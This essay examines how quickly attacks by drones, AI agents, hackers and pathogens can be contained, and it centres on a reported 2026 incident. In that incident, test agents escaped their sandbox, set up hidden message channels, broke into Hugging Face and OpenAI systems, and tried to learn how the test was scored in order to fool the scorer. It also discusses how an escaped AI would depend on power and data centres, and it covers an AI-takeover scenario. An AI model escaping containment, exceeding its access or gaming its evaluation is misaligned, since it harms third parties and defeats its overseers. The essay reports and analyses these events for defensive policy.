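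The hardest change for police is that there may be nobody at the scene to shoot or arrest. When a person steers a drone by radio, officers can stop it by finding the operator or jamming the link. The Switchblade drone needed a working radio link, but Russell and his co-authors described a Pentagon programme to develop drones that could keep operating with intermittent contact. Jamming achieves little against a drone that needs no link, and arresting the person who launched it can prevent his next attack but doesn't stop the one under way.

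If an attack is autonomous, no human ordered it, so police can't make even that arrest. People may have sold the drones or carried them to the site without knowing the purpose, and detaining them would not necessarily stop the AI system from finding others. In Madison's figures, 55 per cent of attacks ended when the attackers fled, surrendered or killed themselves, but sirens won't make drones do the same. The drones will stop when they run out of power or explosives, when defenders bring them down, or when the AI system calls them off.

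## Cyberattacks by AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that runs commands and uses software by itself to complete a task. If one breaks into a company's network, police can't see it as they could a drone, and officers who go to the company's office will find nothing to shoot down and no one to arrest. They will have to ask the company's engineers what is happening.

An organization's own engineers are nearly always the first to respond to a cyberattack on it, because their employer owns the computers and they already have administrators' rights over them. Soldiers don't have those rights and don't know which machines matter. The engineers first need to isolate the affected machines from the rest of the network, revoke the passwords and digital keys the intruder has stolen, and close the accounts it is using. An engineer with the right permissions can often do this from a desk in minutes.

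Unlike a single company, state cyber defenders can warn other likely victims, compare evidence from many networks, and get legal power over machines whose owners do nothing. But they tend to act later. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft announced that hackers were breaking into servers running its Exchange email software. Six weeks later, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had obtained a court order and removed the hackers' tools from hundreds of American servers. Many owners had already cleaned up their own servers by then, and the FBI dealt with some of the servers that were still infected.

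The police mainly contribute by tracing and arresting people afterwards. As with drones, this is of little use when nobody ordered the attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its AI models could hack. The test agents were supposed to stay in a sealed environment, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human told them to do this. The incident fits the definition of an autonomous attack, except that the harm was modest.

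OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates below. The times are in UTC and come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and from Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
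|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace an alert to agents in a hacking test, and advise that there is no need to stop it |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software store, takes it offline and replaces it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11 July, 04:40 | An agent reads files from a Hugging Face server |
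| 11 July, afternoon | Agents begin running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and stops the tests |
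| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face and OpenAI were each describing their own failures. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it had to rely heavily on AI tools, which it called "often-unreliable", to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. It also took some technical timings from the two companies, so the accounts aren't fully independent, but they agree on the order of events.

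### When the attack stopped, and who stopped it

About 58 hours passed between the first time an agent read a file from Hugging Face's servers and the last recorded action. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes a matching estimate from Hugging Face of roughly two and a half days. The attack lasted four and a half days if counted from the earliest action that Hugging Face recovered, which took place before the agents reached its servers.

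The break-in lasted 58 hours, from early on a Saturday to Monday afternoon. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday. Its security tools had already produced several warnings, but nobody had raised their priority or put them together, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary on a technology company's blog. If Hugging Face did find the intruder on Monday, detecting and recognizing the attack took more than 40 of the 58 hours, and locking the agents out took at most 14. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

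The attack had also weakened before the lock-out. At about 01:30 on Sunday, a large share of the agents stopped running, including the ones coordinating the attack. METR suspects that some outside process stopped them, since they had not been discussing a shared deadline, but it doesn't know what the process was. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking anyone, so this was probably not a response to the attack.

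The daily counts that noze gives add up to about 17,600 actions, around 44 per cent of them on Saturday and only 6 per cent on Monday. Hugging Face recovered the records of these actions from one outside machine that the agents used, so the count is incomplete. Still, the agents had done most of what they did to Hugging Face before anyone there cut them off.

Hugging Face eventually contained the attack on its own systems, but nobody had neutralised it, and the agents were still running at OpenAI. Over the next six days, agents attacked OpenAI's internal network. On 19 July some of them gained administrator access to one of its clusters, a group of servers managed together. In another test that day, agents running on a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of the software store.

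Only OpenAI could switch the agents off. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they might be investigating the same incident.

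OpenAI moved quickly once it knew about the attack. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to pass messages. Neutralising the agents took longer. By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down everything that used the family of models mainly responsible, but it then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July.

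Containment took 58 hours on Hugging Face's systems. Containing the whole attack took 12 days from 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet, or 24 days if the first hostile act was on 26 June, when agents first took over OpenAI's software store.

The state played little part in the response. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but companies locked out the agents, traced them and shut them down. Schneier on Security asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A prosecution might make AI companies more careful, but it would come long after the attack had been contained. The same post argued that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had been Chinese, and for several days Hugging Face didn't know whose model it was.

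### What the attack cost

The agents did little lasting damage. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, which seemed to be connected to hacking tests. They also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download.

Most of the known cost came from the response. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and hired outside investigators, while its staff worked around the clock. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it also had to rebuild a cluster and delayed the training of its most advanced models. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of AI computing to investigate the agents' behaviour.

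The damage was not low because of fast containment. According to noze, the agents obtained a credential at 22:43 on Saturday that gave them administrator control over several of Hugging Face's clusters. They kept some access for another 39 hours. An attacker who wanted to wipe servers could probably have wiped many in that time.

The agents were trying to get a good score on the hacking test, not to do damage. Hugging Face believed they had come to steal the answers. METR, which could read their reasoning, concluded that they already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The fourth premise, that an attack does little harm before responders act, was true here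 because of the agents' goal.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and this seems fair. It was a limited harm that revealed a larger danger.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face found the intruder itself, but the US government had to be told about a breach of Medicare, its health insurance programme mainly for older people. AI agents gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and nobody told the government until 10 September, 84 days later.

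The twelve-week delay matters because a victim who doesn't know about a break-in can't replace stolen passwords, check records for changes or look for anything the intruder left behind. Unless the government's own defenders had noticed the break-in, none of that could begin until the twelve weeks were over. American military strength would have made no difference during that time. The delay doesn't measure how long containment took, because the agents' access may have lasted only minutes.

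### Software that spreads by itself

Attacks by people without AI have sometimes moved much faster than OpenAI's agents did. The best examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs from 2017 that copied themselves from computer to computer.

WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017. It locked the files on each computer and demanded money, and within days it had infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. Marcus Hutchins, a private citizen who worked as a security researcher in England, largely contained the attack by luck on its first afternoon. He found an unregistered web address in the program's code and registered it, not knowing that the program checked this address and stopped if it got an answer.

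Even so, WannaCry disrupted about a third of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017). More than half of the disrupted trusts had no locked machines. Some had switched off their own systems as a precaution because they hadn't received central advice early enough. An earlier warning from the state might have prevented some of the disruption these shutdowns caused.

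NotPetya came about six weeks later. It looked like another ransomware attack, but victims couldn't recover their files even if they paid. Andy Greenberg reported in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) that it took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. The shipping company Maersk needed more than two hours to disconnect its global network and about ten days to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. The White House put the total damage at around $10 billion.

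Two hours is 160 times as long as the bank's network lasted, though it is well within the "minutes or hours" that sceptics expect. For a victim of NotPetya, almost all of the harm was committed harm by the time anyone could act, and backups mattered more than a fast response.

By comparison, OpenAI's agents were slow, taking just under 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server to administrator control of several clusters. But they could adapt, whereas WannaCry followed fixed instructions, which is why a single web address could stop it everywhere. OpenAI's agents lost their message system when the company replaced its software store on 6 July. The next test agents started running at about 21:00 on 7 July, and within 20 hours some of them had found a new way to communicate.

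The agents' recovery counts against the third premise, that the attacker can't replace what it loses. Defenders owned the computers the agents ran on, so they had far more power over these agents than over any human hacker. They used some of that power, and the agents still recovered in less than a day.

### How long intruders usually have

Security companies publish figures on break-ins, nearly all of which are carried out by people. Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders in its 2024 cases went undetected for a median of 11 days. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, reported in its *2025 Global Threat Report* that criminals in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to get from the first computer they broke into to a second one. The fastest took 51 seconds.

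These figures suggest that defenders have less than an hour to confine a typical intruder to one machine, but often take more than a week to notice the intrusion.

Both datasets are biased, though. Mandiant sees only the break-ins somebody found and thought serious enough to call in outside investigators. It misses those that security software blocked within minutes, which would lower the median if counted, and those nobody has found, which would raise it. CrowdStrike's average includes only intruders who reached a second machine, and the company has a commercial interest in making attackers look fast.

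A short detection time doesn't always mean the victim avoided damage, either. Mandiant's median detection time was only 5 days when the attackers themselves revealed the break-in, usually by demanding a ransom. In those cases, the victim often learned of the attack because the damage was already done.

By these standards, Hugging Face did well. It took roughly two days to detect an intruder working at machine speed over a weekend. Most organisations have less technical skill and fewer spare computers for analysing an attack.

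### What AI does to warning and response times

AI can shorten the time an attacker needs because each agent works quickly and agents can share discoveries. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message system and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Participation began to climb steeply less than an hour and a half after one agent worked out how to read files from a Hugging Face server. A human gang would struggle to brief hundreds of members that fast, let alone find enough people with the skills. While agents are still joining, an attack like this can behave like the doubling case described earlier, in which an hour's delay allows more damage the later it comes.

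OpenAI still had plenty of warning but didn't make use of it. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team noticed agents using the message system and reaching the internet. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July followed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. By OpenAI's own account, the leaders who handled the July alert didn't grasp that the agents were talking to each other, or why it mattered.

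This gives sceptics some support. Large numbers of agents are easy to notice. On 4 July they used the software store so heavily that it stopped working, which prompted the investigation the next day. The agents also got in each other's way, and they attacked Hugging Face to get round a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, but it had switched them off to measure what the models could do. If they would have, OpenAI could have contained the attack far sooner with tools it already had. This is the company's own claim, but it is plausible because the agents often wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking a company outside their task.

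AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face's detection system uses a language model to sort real threats from harmless alerts, which is how the company first spotted the break-in. The company then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 events in hours, work that would usually take days. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the passwords and keys the agents had taken, because the agents had disguised their data. AI-assisted analysis recovered the rest. Without that analysis, the company might have declared itself safe while most of the stolen credentials still worked.

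The first commercial AI models that Hugging Face tried refused to help it investigate an attack, because their safety rules couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. A defender who discovers this problem during an attack loses time finding another model while the attacker can continue.

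Patching shows the limits of AI's help most clearly. AI can find software flaws before attackers do, and OpenAI has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its key systems. It also told JFrog, the company that makes the software store, about the previously unknown flaws its agents had exploited, so that JFrog could fix them for every customer. But a patch protects only the machines it is installed on. Microsoft released a fix two months before the WannaCry attack for the flaw it exploited, but the hospitals that suffered hadn't installed it or were running systems too old to receive it automatically. AI may cut the time needed to write a patch from weeks to hours without helping hospitals test and install it any faster.

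AI probably helps attackers more in the first hours of a break-in and defenders more in the clean-up. Attackers can let their agents act at once, while most defenders still want a person to approve a step that might shut down their own business. Defenders can avoid much of this delay by deciding in advance which accounts and machines their software may cut off without approval, as navies did with automatic missile defence.

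Attacks by people using similar agents may be harder to contain. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. A criminal running such a model on rented computers won't shut it down when contacted by a journalist, and may well want to cause damage.

### Why cyberattacks have not caused mass deaths

No known cyberattack has killed people on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks, but this is not good evidence that defenders contain intruders quickly. In February 2024, American security agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to the networks of some infrastructure operators for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt the operators' services in a crisis. Although nobody had contained the hackers for years, they killed no one because they had not yet tried to do any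 damage.

Most intruders have aims other than killing people. Criminals want money, and a patient's death in a hospital attack brings them more police attention but no more money. Spies want to stay hidden. States with the skill to attack a power grid or a water supply have to expect retaliation.

It is also hard to kill people by attacking a computer network, because staff can often work without it. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The power companies didn't have to remove the hackers before restoring power. They sent workers to the substations to switch the supply back on by hand, and most customers had power again within hours. The companies' control computers took far longer to repair.

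Cyberattacks do kill people, a few at a time. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals led to the deaths of between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. These deaths are hard to notice because the patients were already ill and no single attack caused many of them. Faster containment would probably have saved some of the patients, because care suffers for as long as the systems are down.

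Containment is therefore only a small part of why the death toll has been low. A larger reason is that the attackers were not trying to kill people, and AI could weaken that protection by giving the skills of a state hacking unit to people who are. Manual controls would still help against them if power companies and hospitals keep enough staff who know how to use them.

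## Biological attacks

Once people have caught a disease, there is no way to stop it as simple as disconnecting a machine to end a cyberattack. An attacker can release a pathogen unnoticed, and the people infected feel well during the incubation period, the time between infection and the first symptoms. By the time a doctor suspects an attack, the attacker may have been gone for days, leaving soldiers with no target. If an AI system organised the release, switching it off would not cure anyone or stop the infected from passing the disease on.

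Biological attacks are the clearest exception to the claim that security forces would contain an early attack within minutes or hours. The people who contain an outbreak are mostly civilians. Clinicians notice an unusual illness, laboratories identify the cause, and public health agencies work out who else is at risk and give them drugs, vaccines or advice to stay at home.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

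In autumn 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Anthrax is a bacterial disease that does not normally spread from person to person, and antibiotics can prevent it if people take them soon enough after exposure. Most of the dates below come from *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002).

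| Date in 2001 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September | Postmark on the first letters |
| 22 September | The first victim falls ill |
| 3–4 October | Laboratories identify anthrax in a patient in Florida |
| 9 October | Postmark on the letters to the senators |
| 12 October | One of these letters passes through a sorting centre in Washington |
| 15 October | A senator's staff open it |
| 16 October | Four postal workers in the Washington area fall ill |
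| 14 November | The last victim falls ill |

The anthrax attack was recognized just over two weeks after the first letters were posted. By then, all nine people in the first group of victims were ill, and the attacker posted more letters five days later. In total, 22 people caught anthrax and five died.

The senator's staff saw powder in the envelope and a note that mentioned anthrax, and they promptly began taking antibiotics. Nasal swabs from 28 people who might have been exposed in the building tested positive, but none of the senator's staff fell ill. Jernigan and colleagues thought the antibiotics had almost certainly prevented disease among the staff.

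The postal workers had handled the envelope three days before it was opened. Investigators did not expect a sealed envelope to be dangerous. They visited the sorting centre on 20 October, after one of its workers was admitted to hospital late on 19 October, according to *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001*. Two of the four workers who fell ill on 16 October died.

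An incubation period hides an attack, but it also gives responders time to treat exposed people before they fall ill. Among six postal workers whose exposure date could be estimated, symptoms began after an average of 4.5 days. Antibiotics on 15 October, the day Senate staff opened the letter, might have saved the two men who died, so their deaths were probably still preventable then. Responders acted quickly enough at the Senate but too slowly at the sorting centre, because nobody had realised the postal workers were in danger.

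Police played a secondary role at first. Health officials initially treated the Florida case as a possible natural infection, though they told the police because anthrax is so rare. *Collaboration Between Public Health and Law Enforcement* says police involvement grew dramatically after a second Florida case made it clear that the infections were deliberate. Even then, the attacks seem to have ended because the attacker stopped sending letters. The US Justice Department did not name its suspect, a government scientist, until 2008, nearly seven years after public health agencies had contained the outbreak. He had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him.

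### Why people noticed the Tokyo sarin attack at once

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked Tokyo with both biological and chemical weapons, and the authorities responded to them very differently.

In the summer of 1993, cult members released anthrax bacteria from their headquarters in eastern Tokyo. Neighbours made 118 complaints about the smell in one day, as Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004) recount in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*. The cult refused to let officials inspect the building. The officials found no obvious danger to health, and they refrigerated a sample but did not test it for bacteria. Police uncovered the cult's biological work only in 1995, and the public learned what had happened in May 1996, almost three years after the release. A later survey of local doctors found no cases of anthrax. If the attack had worked, the authorities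 would first have learned of it when people fell ill.

At about 8 a.m. on 20 March 1995, the cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The first emergency call came at 8:09, according to *The Tokyo Subway Sarin Attack* (Okumura, Suzuki and colleagues, 1998). Within an hour, calls had come from 15 stations and police had restricted access to them. Soldiers arrived within a few hours to decontaminate the stations and trains, although by law they needed a request from the local government and the prime minister's consent.

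Even here, responders took longer to recognise what had happened than to detect that something was wrong. The ambulance control centre did not at first realise that all the calls had one cause, and the fire department misidentified the chemical. Police identified sarin at about 11:00, and hospitals learned this from television.

The authorities largely contained the sarin attack within hours, as the sceptics would expect. It still killed 13 people, and 6,226 reported injuries to the police, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*. Okumura and colleagues report that 135 of the 1,364 ambulance workers sent to the stations also developed symptoms, most of them probably from breathing vapour from victims' clothes.

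How quickly people respond to a chemical or biological attack depends on whether anyone at the scene can tell that it has happened. People reacted to the anthrax letter to the Senate the same day, even though it was a biological attack, because they could see the powder and read the note.

### Outbreaks that keep spreading

Anthrax stops infecting people once nobody else is exposed to the spores, but a contagious disease can keep spreading from person to person without further action by the attacker. No known attack has started a pandemic, so the best evidence on timing comes from natural outbreaks. In *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, Zhang, Lopez-Gatell and colleagues (2013) reconstructed how health officials discovered the H1N1 "swine flu" of 2009.

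The earliest confirmed cases of the 2009 swine flu pandemic were in central Mexico on 24 February. The illness was easy to mistake for ordinary winter flu. On 1 April, a US Navy laboratory in San Diego found a flu virus it could not classify while testing an experimental diagnostic device. The sample went to two more laboratories before the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified a new strain on 14 April, seven weeks after the first confirmed cases. Mexico City closed its schools ten days later.

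By then, swine flu had crossed borders. The United States began vaccinating people on 5 October, and the CDC estimated that 12,469 Americans died in the first year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *A look back at swine flu*.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the world could have responded at most about a week earlier, which would not have stopped the virus from reaching other countries. Without the previous decade's improvements to laboratories and alert systems, the response could have come much later. If infections doubled every week, for example, recognising the outbreak a week earlier would reduce growth from 128-fold to 64-fold, which would still leave health workers with far too many people to trace.

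Seven weeks is not typical. Many governments now use a target called 7-1-7, which means detecting an outbreak within seven days, notifying the authorities within one more, and completing the early response within another seven. An agency that just meets all three deadlines takes 15 days.

Detection times vary widely between countries. In Thailand, the median was zero days across 1,435 events in 2024 and 2025, and half of the events met the full 7-1-7 target, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* reports a median of 6 days across 134 events in Liberia, where the slowest detection took 69 days. For 2017 to 2019, *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* reports medians of 8 days to detect an outbreak and 77 days to end it.

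These figures include only outbreaks that somebody found, and many were of diseases that local doctors already knew. Thailand's median also covers many less serious events. Officials there detected 85 per cent of all events in time, but only 71 per cent of those involving dangerous communicable diseases. A deliberate release might be easier to spot than a new flu if it made many people ill at once with something doctors don't normally see. If the first symptoms looked like a common illness, detection could take as long as it did for H1N1.

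### What police can do beforehand

Police have their best chance of stopping a biological attack before the release, while they can still watch the attacker and seize equipment. By March 1995, the Tokyo police were planning raids on Aum Shinrikyo and had received protective suits from the military. The cult found out and attacked the subway to forestall the raids, as Olson (1999) explains in *Aum Shinrikyo*. The police raided its buildings within 48 hours and arrested more than 200 key members over the following weeks. The arrests came too late to help the people already poisoned, but did much to neutralise the cult. With a few more days' warning, the police might have prevented the attack.

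Governments can also control supplies. The research organisation RAND recommends several layers of protection, including limits on access to AI capabilities, precursor screening, misuse detection, and deterrence, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

AI companies are a new source of warnings. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had blocked scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). One user was working on a mosquito-borne virus, apparently for a military research body. Anthropic admitted that it could not always tell weapons work from medical research, and it blocked the work without waiting for certainty, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. A company can watch for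 such misuse only while people use a model through its own service. If someone downloads a model and runs it privately, nobody else sees the questions.

### How much AI helps an attacker

Aum Shinrikyo was worth about $1.5 billion by one leader's estimate, yet none of its biological attacks caused reported injuries. Olson noted that the group had struggled to recruit biologists. One worry is that AI could supply the expertise such a group lacks.

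Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus, using a harmless virus. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

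The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The other results were slightly more favourable to AI. People who had it did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. They also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

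The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The tasks were also easier than a real attack, because they left out steps such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But a real attacker might have more skill than these novices, or better AI. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

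The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of virologists, but those models are now old. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, could not meaningfully help even a skilled user with dangerous biological research. It says its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work, and it has tightened its restrictions as a result. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also updated the threshold it uses for AI that could help develop new biological and chemical weapons.

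OpenAI has begun to test skills closer to those of a working scientist. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests of whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments, invent new methods in computational biology, and carry out a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms by itself. These tests are exploratory and run on a computer, and Hong and colleagues had found that models with excellent scores on such tests gave beginners little help in the laboratory. The gap between test scores and practical help may be narrower for experts, or for anyone with access to an automated laboratory.

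Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, told The Irish Times for *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that a real, large-scale bioweapon incident was possible within a year. He gave no probability. Nobody has publicly tested the newest models in a trial like Hong's.

All of this evidence is about how likely an attack is to succeed. Better AI for attackers could increase the expected harm without making outbreaks harder to detect, because the existing delays of days or weeks would apply to more attacks.

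### Defences that need no warning

Societies could also make it harder for disease to spread. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that such defences would blunt even a pandemic made by a superintelligent AI. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI secretly infects almost everyone on Earth and then kills them within hours.

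He suggested that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission fourfold, people learning immediately that they were infected and isolating themselves could cut it another threefold, and stronger immune defences could cut it a further 1.5 times. Together, these measures could cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). One person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so measles could no longer sustain itself. Sensors that read the genes of unfamiliar viruses in the environment would also make it much harder to release a virus undetected.

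Air filters, like the locked doors in the American shootings, protect people before anyone knows there is an attack. But they have to be in most of the places where people infect each other. If half of transmission happened in buildings without clean air, the fourfold reduction would shrink to 1.6-fold and the total reduction to about 7-fold. Measles would still spread, but the 2009 flu would not, because each flu case infected only about 1.5 other people.

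Buterin thought that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, but that an AI might not attack if it expected the attack to fail even partly. His argument also assumes that the AI does not control all local security forces, cannot disable every country's defences at once, and has not persuaded people that defending themselves is pointless.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that the defenders in it have no AI they can trust. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he agreed that a rival company with a loyal AI could foil any particular plan, including a biological one, if it prepared carefully. But if all the most capable systems are hostile, they also design the filters and vaccines, and can sabotage them. He feared that even a loyal AI would lose if it were six months behind. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought a six-month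 lag might be fine, because installing physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years.

Kokotajlo's objection is strong against a superintelligent AI that controls its own opposition. It matters much less for an early attack by people using AI, since health agencies could use models at least as good as the attackers'. The agencies would struggle more to get equipment into millions of buildings beforehand. Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, doubted that anyone would do this in time, noting that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast defences.

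## What attackers depend on: power, computing, parts and people

Responders who can't reach an attacker directly may still be able to cut off something it needs. Attackers need many things that other people control, from electricity to mail-order DNA. But cutting off one of these contains an attack only if the loss stops the attacker before the attack is over.

Suppose responders cut off a supply t hours after an attack begins, and the attacker can continue for s hours with what it already has. If the attack would otherwise last D hours, cutting the supply makes a difference only if t + s is less than D. A computer without a battery stops as soon as it loses power, so s is zero. A drone in the air needs no more parts, so closing the factory that made it has no effect on that attack, even if responders do so immediately.

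### Supplies for people who use AI

The developer of a commercial AI model can close a customer's account in minutes, and a government can act through the developer. In 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government temporarily put the model under export controls because of its hacking abilities (Binder, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). But neither a company nor a government can take back a model that someone has already downloaded, such as the one Hugging Face used to investigate its intruders.

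Closing an account also helps only while the attacker still needs the model. It immediately stops his agents inside a hospital's network if the model runs on the developer's servers, but it doesn't stop a shooting he used the model to plan last month.

Attackers often rent the computers they work from, and police can seize those. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread other malicious software. Emotet was running again that November. The ransomware gang LockBit had a new website within a week of police seizing its servers in February 2024. The third premise is that attackers can't replace what they lose, but Emotet's operators and LockBit could. Both seizures also followed long investigations, so they are poor evidence that police could find an unknown attacker's servers within hours.

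Freezing an attacker's money is slower still, because he may already have spent it. The 9/11 Commission, a US government inquiry, estimated that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost the plotters $400,000 to $500,000, a sum that is hard to spot among ordinary bank transfers. In May 2021, hackers extorted about $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. Investigators recovered about $2.3 million a month later, which may discourage other criminals, but this came after the company's pipeline had been shut for several days.

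Controls on drone parts have a poor record against states. Ukrainian intelligence officials traced 40 of the 52 components in one captured Iranian drone to American companies, despite years of American sanctions on Iran. A small group would find smuggling harder than Iran does, but it would need far fewer parts and could buy hobby drones legally.

Companies that make DNA to order did poorly as a checkpoint in a 2023 test, even though there are fewer of them and many screen their orders. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent 38 of these companies disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 flu virus, and 36 supplied the fragments.

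Suppliers have been most useful before an attack. In early 2004, staff at a storage depot in London told police about 600 kilograms of fertiliser in a customer's unit. Police secretly replaced it with a harmless substance, watched the plotters for several more weeks and then arrested them. This required an alert employee and plenty of time. Once an attacker has collected fertiliser, drones or DNA, the supplier has no control over how he uses them.

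### The five survival dependencies

An AI system acting on its own would need many of the same things, and would need some of them continuously to keep running. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, groups these needs into at least five categories: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power. He argues that an advanced AI would need all five to operate globally, but that some might be enough for it to survive in one place or region.

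Data centres contain most of the chips that can run a large AI model. While an AI runs in one data centre, whoever owns the building can switch it off. Gruetzemacher describes a short window after an AI escapes, when it still depends on computers that people can identify. Later it might have copies in many data centres, or on consumer devices such as home computers.

The copies need networks to reach one another and their targets. A copy can keep running without the internet, but it can do little harm unless it already controls something dangerous at its own site.

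Gruetzemacher lists robots to do the physical work, such as replacing a failed cooling fan or clearing a fallen tree from a power line. People do nearly all of this work now, so an AI currently depends on technicians instead. Production means the mines and factories that supply spare parts, robots and chips. Power includes generating stations and the grid.

These dependencies differ enormously in how soon an AI would stop without them. The times below are rough estimates, not Gruetzemacher's.

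| What the AI loses | When the loss takes effect |
|---|---|
| Power | At once, or after hours or days if the site has backup generators |
| A data centre | At once for the copies running there, while copies elsewhere continue |
| Networks | At once for anything the AI does outside its own site |
| Technicians or repair robots | Days to months, as equipment breaks |
| Factories making spare parts | Months, as stocks run out |
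| Factories making chips | Years |

If AI Impacts is right that a graphics processor lasts five to seven years, a collection of processors of mixed ages would lose about a sixth of them each year. Over the 58 hours of the break-in at Hugging Face, it would lose roughly one in 900, so closing every chip factory in the world on the first morning would not have affected the attack.

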